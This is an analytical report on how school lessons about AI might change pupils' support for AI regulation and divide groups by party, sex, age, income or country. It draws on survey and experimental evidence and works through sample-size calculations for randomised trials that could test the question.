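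Suppose supporters of two parties both start with average support of 60 out of 100 for a rule. Their leaders then take opposite sides, and everyone who notices moves 10 points towards their own leader. Among people who know a lot about AI, 80% notice, because they also follow the news. Among the rest, 30% notice. The gap between the parties is then:

Know a lot about AI: 68 − 52 = 16 points

Know little about AI: 63 − 57 = 6 points

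In this example, a survey would show a wider gap among people who know more about AI, even though that knowledge changed nobody's mind. A lesson on how chatbots work would not widen the gap, but a lesson on where each party stands might.

American voters do not yet see AI as an issue that clearly divides the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he has. On AI regulation, 22% of each party said she would have done about the same, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. The gap between the parties was also smallest on AI, though still large, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying she would have done better. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial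 Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (September 2026) describes a significant Democratic advantage among voters.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined why early AI laws in American states often had support from both parties. They surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2% of those they invited, and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who campaigns for those tools, and which existing policy area the issue joins. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised and AI became tied to subjects the parties already disputed.

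Teachers make some of the same choices. If a teacher explains biased algorithms through policing, pupils may bring in what they already think about the police, but the direction of the effect is hard to guess. Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support police use of AI for purposes such as predicting crime, despite trusting the police less.

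Politicians were divided by party over AI regulation before most of the public had thought about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive of AI regulation in general and of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair.

National leaders are now taking more public positions on AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders in Congress twice tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI, after which Trump ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. But in September 2026 he also signed an accord with AI companies on voluntary safety commitments. Reuters later reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Also in September,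 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Democratic Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine.

Trump's supporters may infer from his accord that audits are acceptable when companies agree to them, so these signals are not a call for Republicans to oppose safety measures. Sanders and Casar want the law to ban some systems outright. Lessons about audits may therefore divide the parties less than lessons about bans.

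Leaders could also influence opinion on less familiar policies. YouGov (2026) found that 11% of Americans were unsure whether AI should be more or less regulated, but 30% were unsure whether the federal government should block states' own AI laws. Pupils are likely to be unsure about such questions too, so the first position they hear could come from a teacher's explanation.

### Experiments on political messages

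The evidence so far doesn't show that messages about AI polarise people further. The survey experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy described earlier also tested short statements by an invented politician. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports how each statement changed the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

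| Statement | Change in the share who wanted intervention, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI will harm jobs and working conditions, so workers need protection | +6.7 | < .001 |
| AI could do good and harm, so government should promote it and protect workers | +4.0 | .001 |
| AI will raise productivity and create jobs, so government should promote it | −2.6 | .033 |

The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI. The other two statements raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. People moved towards arguments they had not already accepted, which is the opposite of what motivated reasoning predicts. The statements' effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or knowledge of AI.

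Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of optimistic, pessimistic and balanced petitions. Overall, the statements made people less likely to favour the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one. But they made some groups more likely to do so, including people over 65 and people not in work, education or training. The researchers compared many groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

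The effects on policy opinions had disappeared a couple of months later, when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. The politician was also fictitious, so the experiment tested how people respond to arguments, not whether they follow their own party's leaders.

Margalit and Raviv also found that people were willing to change their views. They had either a human or an AI "boss" assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers. Working for the AI did not change people's attitudes to using AI in public decisions, but information about the technology did, even when it conflicted with their earlier views or their own experience. If pupils respond the same way, lessons about AI will affect their opinions more than using AI in class will.

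*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) is a closer test of party cues. It used a representative American survey to vary both what a message about AI said and who it came from, then measured support for AI rules. The abstract describes the design but not the results. Another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to finish in November 2026. It would ask participants to think about one part of their identity, such as their economic position, and then measure their support for policies on inequality, retraining, national security and discrimination.

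Experiments on other subjects suggest how strong party cues might affect support for AI rules. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans where the parties stood on an invented trade agreement. Support fell when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. If the same is true of AI rules, a Republican pupil could turn against a rule just because prominent Democrats back it.

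A cue can also reduce trust in a source. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found, in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, that warning people a chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Families might similarly discount an AI course if they heard that it came from the other party.

But public attention does not always divide the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that between early 2026 and that summer, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap between the parties narrowed slightly, from 18 points to 15, even with an election approaching. Leaders' positions may have mattered less because a data centre affects its neighbours whichever party they support.

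### Girls and boys

Women are warier of AI than men. Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive one. Women were also more likely to say AI was advancing too quickly (68% against 58%). Gottfried and colleagues note that surveys of teenagers show similar differences between the sexes.

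Men say they know more about AI, so it might seem that lessons would make girls as optimistic as boys. The Pew figures suggest otherwise. About 55% of men and 41% of women had heard a lot about AI, a difference of 14 percentage points. Among all adults who had heard a lot, 20% expected a positive effect on society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. If awareness caused that whole difference, giving women the same awareness as men would raise their optimism by about:

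0.14 × (20 − 13) = 1 percentage point

The actual difference in optimism is 11 points. Tested knowledge of AI might matter more than having heard a lot about it, but lessons would probably still leave most of the gap in place.

These are opinions of AI, not of laws. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) comes somewhat closer to measuring support for rules. It found that women in Germany and the United States were more supportive than men of moderating AI systems, especially to make them safer and less biased. A lesson on harms might raise support more among boys because fewer of them were worried to begin with. But it might affect girls more if the examples were harms that mainly affect them, such as fake sexual images. No study described here has compared these possibilities.

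### Younger and older people

The youngest adults in these polls are the closest to pupils in age. Using AI has evidently not been enough to make young Americans approve of it. In the Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, but only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 48% expected a negative one. In older age groups, 35% to 39% expected a negative effect.

Age makes less difference to support for regulation. In the Annenberg survey from summer 2026, 74% of people under 30 thought the government had done too little, compared with 64% of those aged 30 to 49 and 70% of those aged 65 or over. In the spring survey, the oldest group was the most supportive. Each survey included only about 210 people under 30, so the margin of error for that group is roughly 8 points.

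Young Americans care much less than older ones about their country leading the world in AI. Pew Research Center found that 26% of those under 30 thought this was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 or over. If pupils are like young adults, the argument that rules would help China may persuade fewer of them than of their grandparents.

Teenagers may differ from people in their twenties, who are more likely to have jobs to lose. The German pupils described earlier overwhelmingly wanted rigorous testing of AI tools, but that result does not show whether views differed by gender or political background.

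School lessons could also change the gap in support between pupils and adults, because adults do not attend them. Some adults may learn from their children, as parents did in the North Carolina climate experiment, and that would make the change smaller.

### Richer and poorer pupils

People with higher incomes are more familiar with AI and more hopeful about it. In the Pew survey, 60% of upper-income adults had heard a lot about AI and 66% used chatbots, compared with 44% and 41% of lower-income adults. About 23% of upper-income adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 14% of lower-income adults. Lower-income adults were also more often unsure (19% compared with 8%).

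Greater optimism does not necessarily mean less support for rules. High earners wanted more regulation than low earners in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

If poorer pupils are more often unsure, lessons may give more of them an opinion for the first time, but the direction is hard to predict. After learning about self-driving vehicles, a lorry driver's son might want a law to slow their adoption, or he might want the government to pay for retraining.

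*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. People who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to delay or prevent job losses, while more optimistic people favoured education and retraining. These beliefs tended to follow party lines. Lessons on AI and work could therefore lead pupils from different backgrounds to want different policies, even if they all ended up wanting the government to act.

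### Differences between countries

American party politics is a poor guide to opinion in other countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a poll of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries, in which views on AI divided by country rather than ideology. The seven-country survey discussed earlier had a similar pattern.

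Attitudes to AI still differ by party in some places. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more favourable to AI moderation than supporters of other parties, which matched what their leaders were saying. But voters may have chosen parties that already shared their views, so this does not show that the leaders changed anyone's mind.

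The same message may have similar effects in different countries. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between the United States, Germany and Italy in how people responded to their statements. But national curricula differ, so if support changed differently in two countries, the cause could be the lessons, the pupils or the political system.

### Who gets the lessons

Groups can also move apart because one of them has more lessons. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of pupils in groups 0 and 1 who receive AI lessons. In the formula from the first section, the gap in support was c before lessons and c + d after everyone had them. If only some pupils have lessons, it becomes:

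gap = c + b(p₁ − p₀) + dp₁

The term b(p₁ − p₀) is the effect of unequal access, and dp₁ is the effect of one group responding differently from the other.

Suppose average support starts at 65 among richer pupils and 60 among poorer pupils. Lessons raise the support of every pupil who has them by 10 points, so d is zero. If 80% of richer pupils and 40% of poorer pupils have lessons, the averages rise to 73 and 64. The gap grows from 5 points to 9, even though both groups respond to lessons in the same way. If lessons instead lowered support by 10 points, the averages would fall to 57 and 56. The same unequal access would then shrink the gap in support to 1 point while widening the gap in knowledge.

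Access to AI lessons already varies between and within countries, as the curricula described earlier show. Optional courses may widen the gap by attracting pupils who already like technology. A compulsory course could narrow it, because poorer pupils are less likely than richer ones to have a parent who uses AI and can explain it. They would have more to gain from learning about it at school, provided their schools had teachers who could teach it.

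### The groups compared

In this table, "measured" findings come from adults unless the entry mentions pupils or teenagers. "Inferred" means the entry goes beyond what researchers tested, and "unknown" means the evidence above gives no good basis for a prediction.

| Groups | Present gap | How knowledge acts within each group | Expected effect of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans: support for rules | Measured: 80% and 58% say the government has done too little | Measured for short political statements: no significant difference in response by ideology or by AI knowledge. Unknown for lessons | Inferred: both parties' supporters move the same way while party cues are mixed; the gap may widen if leaders take opposite sides |
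| Democrats and Republicans: trust in the regulator | Measured: 74% and 61% lack confidence | Unknown | Unknown: trust seems to depend heavily on which party governs |
| Girls and boys | Measured: women are warier of AI than men, and teenagers show a similar difference | Inferred: differences in awareness explain little of the gap among adults | Inferred: most of the gap in wariness remains. Unknown for support for rules |
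| Younger and older people | Measured: adults under 30 expect more harm, but there is no consistent age gap in US support for regulation | Unknown | Inferred: any effect on pupils changes the gap between generations, because few adults have lessons |
| Richer and poorer pupils | Measured: richer adults are more hopeful about AI and, across seven countries, want more regulation | Unknown | Inferred: if richer pupils have more lessons, the gap widens if lessons raise support and narrows at first if they lower it |
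| Pupils in different countries | Measured: average support among adults ranges from 4.77 out of 7 in India to 5.59 in China | Measured for short political statements: similar responses in the United States, Germany and Italy. Unknown for lessons | Unknown: both the lessons and the political systems differ |

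## What study would show whether AI lessons raise or polarise support?

Researchers could test this directly by randomly choosing which school classes have AI lessons, then comparing pupils' support for specific rules a year later. They would need about 7,000 pupils to detect a small change in average support, and roughly 12,000 or more to detect an equally small difference between two groups. Public registries list several trials of AI teaching, but none of those described below has support for AI rules as an outcome.

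### What to ask pupils

Pupils would take an AI knowledge test and an opinion survey before the lessons, just after them and a year later. The final survey is important because short political statements about AI changed adults' policy opinions for no more than a couple of months.

The survey should ask about several specific rules, such as labels on AI-made pictures, safety tests before a company releases a powerful model, limits on police face recognition, and a ban on AI smarter than humans. At least one rule should restrict pupils themselves, such as a minimum age for using chatbots. Some rules should address harms the lessons leave out. If support rises for those rules too, the lessons have probably made pupils keener on regulation in general, rather than helping them work out what would prevent the harms they studied.

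Each question should include a "don't know" option, and the study should report the shares of pupils for, against and unsure. Even young children seem to use this option sensibly. For *The Emerging Structure of Political Preferences in Childhood*, Keskintürk, Johnston and Vaisey (2026) put adult survey questions to 228 children aged 10 to 12 in North Carolina and told them that "don't know" was a perfectly good answer. Only 8% gave no opinion of Donald Trump, but 48% gave none on whether the government should reduce inequality. A question about AI audit rules is probably closer to the one about inequality.

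### How many pupils an average effect requires

Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% significance level. If the effect is real, a study with that power has an 80% chance of producing a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. This requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power.

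With n pupils in each of two equal arms, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations. For an effect of 0.10 standard deviations:

0.10 = 2.8 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570

The trial therefore needs about 3,140 pupils in total. If 60% of pupils support a rule, an effect of 0.1 would raise support by about 5 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take four times as many pupils, about 12,560.

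These figures assume that researchers assign pupils to lessons one by one, which is rarely practical in a school. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and often a neighbourhood, so their answers tend to be alike, and 25 classmates provide less information than 25 pupils from different classes. The within-class correlation, ρ, is the share of all variation in answers that lies between classes rather than within them. In a cluster randomised trial, the sample must therefore grow by the "design effect". For classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.05:

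1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

3,140 × 2.2 ≈ 6,900 pupils, or about 276 classes

There are no published correlations for pupils' views on AI rules, but those for other political attitudes give a rough guide. Janmaat (2021) calculated some from an older civics survey of about 41,000 pupils in 13 countries, grouping the countries by type of school system. The correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 for trust in institutions and from 0.08 to 0.15 for ethnic tolerance. The survey covered only one class per school, so these figures include differences between schools. *Segregation and Socialization*, by Kavadias and colleagues, uses a 2009 survey of more than 70,000 pupils. Its appendix reports that differences between schools account for 4.9% of the variation in trust in civic institutions and 6.1% of the variation in views on immigrants' rights.

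A correlation of 0.05 is therefore reasonable but slightly optimistic. At 0.10, the trial would need about 10,700 pupils instead of 6,900. Surveying pupils before the lessons can reduce the number needed. If their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required sample by roughly a quarter.

Test achievement varies much more between schools than motivation and feelings about learning do. *Between-School Variation in Students' Achievement, Motivation, Affect, and Learning Strategies* (Brunner, Keller and colleagues, 2018) analysed PISA data on 1.9 million pupils in 81 countries. The median correlation was 0.40 for achievement and 0.04 for motivation and feelings about learning. If AI knowledge varied as much as achievement, detecting an effect of 0.10 on the test would take about 33,300 pupils. But lessons should change knowledge much more than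 opinion, and detecting an effect of 0.30 would take only about 3,700.

Small studies cannot come close to this precision. With 44 people in each arm, about as many as in each group of the Chinese undergraduate experiment, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is:

2.8 × √(2/44) ≈ 0.6

That is more than twice the largest effect of three years of new politics textbooks in China. If the true effect were 0.10, such a study would usually find no significant effect. Any significant estimate would be at least 0.42 in either direction (1.96 standard errors), which is at least four times too large. Small studies that report large effects may therefore mislead readers as much as those that report none.

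### Why polarisation needs a larger sample

To test for polarisation between groups, researchers have to estimate the effect of lessons in each group and subtract one from the other. This difference is *d* in the formula given at the start. It depends on four averages instead of two, and each comes from only a quarter of the pupils. With N pupils in total, the standard error of an average effect is √(4/N), but for a difference between two effects it is √(16/N), which is twice as large. Detecting a difference of 0.10 therefore takes four times as many pupils:

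4 × 3,140 = 12,560

What clustering adds depends on where the two groups go to school. If every class has equal numbers from both, anything that affects the whole class, such as a brilliant teacher, affects both groups alike and cancels out when researchers compare them. Only the variation within classes remains, so the figure falls slightly:

12,560 × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 11,900

If the groups attend different schools, nothing cancels, and the full design effect applies:

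12,560 × 2.2 ≈ 27,600

Most school systems fall between these extremes. Let s be the share of variation in group membership that lies between classes, and m the number of pupils in a class. The design effect for a difference between groups is then:

(1 − ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (1 + (m − 2)ρ − (m − 1)ρs)

Janmaat used the number of books at home to estimate how far schools separate pupils by social background. The share, s, was 0.05 in Denmark, 0.16 in the United States and 0.21 in Germany. Even the German figure requires a sample of only about 13,800, and an s of 0.5 would require about 16,900. Separation adds little to the sample until it is nearly complete. But these calculations assume that the difference between the groups' responses is the same in every class. If some teachers provoke arguments between the groups and others calm them, researchers will need more classes.

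| What researchers want to detect | Where the pupils are | Pupils needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.10 | Assigned one by one | 3,140 |
| Average effect of 0.10 | Classes of 25 | 6,900 |
| Difference of 0.10 between two groups | Assigned one by one | 12,560 |
| Difference of 0.10 between two groups | Both groups in every class | 11,900 |
| Difference of 0.10 between two groups | Groups in different schools | 27,600 |

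These are the numbers of pupils who must answer the final survey. If a fifth move away or miss the survey after a year, the study must start with about 14,900 pupils to end with 11,900. Tong et al. (2023) worked out sample sizes for this problem and found that power changes little if the missing pupils are concentrated in a few classes. Dropout caused by the lessons themselves would be more serious, because the pupils remaining in the two arms would no longer be comparable.

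### Pupils who are too young to have a party

Democrats and Republicans are the obvious groups to compare in the United States. Teenagers there who name a party already behave much like adult partisans. Tyler and Iyengar (2022), in *Learning to Dislike Your Opponents*, found that 11- to 17-year-olds distrusted the opposing party about as much as their parents' generation, with little change by age. Arceneaux et al. (2025), in *Popularity or Partisanship*, found that teenagers and adults were similarly sceptical of partisan messages on social media. Lessons could therefore divide American pupils by party well before they can vote.

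But many younger pupils have no party. About half of the children in Keskintürk and colleagues' survey called themselves Democrats or Republicans, and 36% did not know or skipped the question. Researchers could use the parents' party instead. In Tyler and Iyengar's 2019 survey, about 81% of young people with a Democratic or Republican parent shared that parent's party, up from 56% in a 1980 survey in Wisconsin. In Keskintürk and colleagues' younger sample, the share was 53%, partly because so many children chose no party.

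Each mismatch makes polarisation harder to see. If 81% of pupils share their parent's party and the other 19% support the opposing one, a true difference of 0.10 between young Democrats and Republicans will look like this:

(0.81 − 0.19) × 0.10 = 0.062

A trial with both groups in every class would need about 31,000 pupils to detect it, instead of 11,900. If the 19% had no party and responded about halfway between the two groups, the trial would need about 18,200.

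Views of well-known politicians may be a better measure for the youngest pupils. Nearly all the children surveyed in North Carolina had a view of Trump, and their views of politicians and parties were closely related. Their opinions on issues such as jobs and health care were less consistent. But the families were better educated than average, and the survey began during a presidential election campaign, when children hear more about candidates than usual.

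Whichever measure researchers choose, they should use it several weeks before the lessons. The lessons might change the answers if researchers asked afterwards, and a question about Trump just before one about AI rules could remind pupils which side they are supposed to take. In countries without competing parties, researchers would do better to compare pupils by sex, family income or trust in the school.

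### Consent and neutrality

A US statute, *Protection of pupil rights* (GovInfo), covers school surveys about the political affiliations or beliefs of pupils or their parents. If such a survey is compulsory and the US Department of Education pays for any part of it, the school must get parental consent, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FAQs*. Some states go further and require parents to actively agree to school surveys, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *State Legal Requirements for Parental Consent for School Based Surveys* (2025). An opinion on banning AI could count as a political belief, so it would be safest to make the survey voluntary and ask for consent everywhere.

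Researchers should collect consent before deciding which classes get the lessons. Otherwise, parents who dislike the idea of AI lessons might refuse only in the classes that get them. Even then, families who distrust the school may be the most likely to refuse, and their children might react differently to the lessons. Recruiting at home instead of through schools would be very slow. Keskintürk and colleagues posted invitations to 12,500 addresses and recruited 168 children.

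Schools in England also have to be politically neutral. *Education Act 1996, Section 407* requires balanced treatment of political issues in state-maintained schools, and the government's guidance, *Political impartiality in schools*, says that all schools must prohibit the promotion of partisan views. According to Schools Week's *Political impartiality guidance*, teachers can present the scientific evidence on climate change as fact and need not include misinformation for balance, but they have to teach possible solutions in a balanced way.

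By analogy, a teacher in England could explain as fact that face recognition makes more mistakes for some groups, but would have to present both sides on whether to ban police from using it. A trial there could not include a lesson that argued only for regulation, even to compare it with a balanced one.

### Three possible designs

A trial could assign each class to one of four sets of lessons, all taking the same number of hours: how AI works, its harms, arguments for and against particular rules, or an unrelated subject. This would show which content changes support and whether any of it divides pupils. Comparing average support after each set of AI lessons with support after the unrelated lessons would require about 13,800 pupils in total. Comparing the effects on two groups of pupils would require about 23,900, in more than 950 classes, even if every class included both groups. Correcting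 for the three comparisons would raise both figures.

The main threat to this design is that pupils and teachers talk to one another. If a class that studied deepfakes shares what it learned with the class next door, the difference between the arms shrinks. Researchers can prevent this by assigning whole schools, but with 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.05, a simple two-arm trial would then need about 18,700 pupils, rather than 6,900, to detect an average effect of 0.10.

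A natural experiment could compare regions that introduce AI lessons in different years, as Cantoni and colleagues did when Chinese provinces introduced new politics textbooks. This would test the lessons that schools actually teach, and could follow pupils for longer than most trials. But regions that introduce AI lessons early may also have other influences on pupils' views, such as a large technology industry or a current dispute over data centres.

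Surveying more pupils would not solve this problem. Suppose events that affect a whole region cause 2% of the variation in how pupils' answers change. If 10 of 20 regions taught AI, the smallest effect researchers could reliably detect would be about 0.19 standard deviations, even if they surveyed every pupil in the country.

The third option is to add opinion questions to an international test, such as the AI literacy assessment planned for PISA in 2029. The IEA, an international education research association, already asks pupils about civic attitudes, and its 2022 study covered 24 education systems. Adding the questions would cost little and would cover many countries. However, the results would show only a correlation between knowledge and opinions, so they could not show how lessons affect support.

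Comparing countries that teach AI with countries that do not would also be imprecise, despite the huge number of pupils. In the 2009 data used by Kavadias and colleagues, differences between countries accounted for 3.1% of the variation in views on immigrants' rights and 6.9% in trust. If views on AI rules varied as much between countries, a comparison of 23 or 24 countries could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

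| Design | What it could show best | Main threat | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with different lesson contents | Which content changes support, and for whom | Lessons spread between classes | Assign whole schools |
| Staggered regional introduction | Effects of ordinary lessons over several years | Other changes in the same regions | Many regions, with surveys for several years before the lessons start |
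| International test linked to opinions | Where knowledge and support go together | Knowledgeable pupils differ in other ways | Measure interest, family background and earlier opinions |

The trial is the best way to find out whether lessons cause polarisation. The regional comparison could then show whether the result holds when ordinary teachers teach the subject without researchers watching. The comparison would have to start soon, because researchers can't survey pupils before the lessons once every region has introduced them.

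### Trials already on the registries

The closest registered trial is *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, a Chinese study of a 45-minute lesson for about 3,000 pupils, which was due to end on 31 July 2026. Its strengths are that the researchers randomise classes within each school and year group, teachers follow a script and record the lesson, and pupils can earn school supplies for doing well on the tasks. The researchers left the registry's field for the smallest detectable effect blank. Assuming 60 classes of 50 and a within-class correlation of 0.05, the trial could detect an average effect on attitudes to AI of about 0.19 standard deviations or more, and a difference between boys and girls of about 0.20 or more. It could therefore miss the smaller effects that one short lesson might have. By the same method, *Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI*, with 1,500 pupils,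 could detect an average effect of about 0.21 or more if its classes had 25 pupils each.

A trial's number of classes can matter more than its number of students. Ho and Tan (2025), in *Can AI Enhance Learning?*, planned to teach about 240 economics students in six classes in Singapore how to use AI for parts of their course. A trial that assigned 240 students individually could detect an effect on attitudes to AI of about 0.36 standard deviations. If it assigned six whole classes instead, and the correlation between classmates' attitudes was 0.05, the smallest effect it could detect would be about 0.8 standard deviations.

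Other registered trials concern the use of AI rather than opinions about it. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot* (Keskar et al., 2026) studies whether university students can learn to write better instructions for AI and whether this affects their exam results. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) tests whether training helps students judge when to rely on AI. Xiong registered the trial only afterwards, so readers cannot check from the registry whether the outcomes were chosen in advance. *Early Exposure to AI Training and Students' Educational Trajectories in Ethiopia* (Melesse, 2026) describes a pilot of AI learning tools and teacher training in rural Ethiopia, meant to prepare for a larger trial.

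In the largest of these trials, *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity*, Bartos et al. (2026) are testing an AI classroom tool with about 3,600 pupils aged 13 and 14 in 124 Czech and Slovak schools. They measure curiosity and test scores, and adding a few questions about support for AI rules to the final survey would cost little. With equal arms and a correlation of 0.05 between pupils in the same school, a trial of this size could detect an average effect on support of about 0.14 standard deviations. The results would show how using AI in class affects support for rules, but not how learning about AI does.
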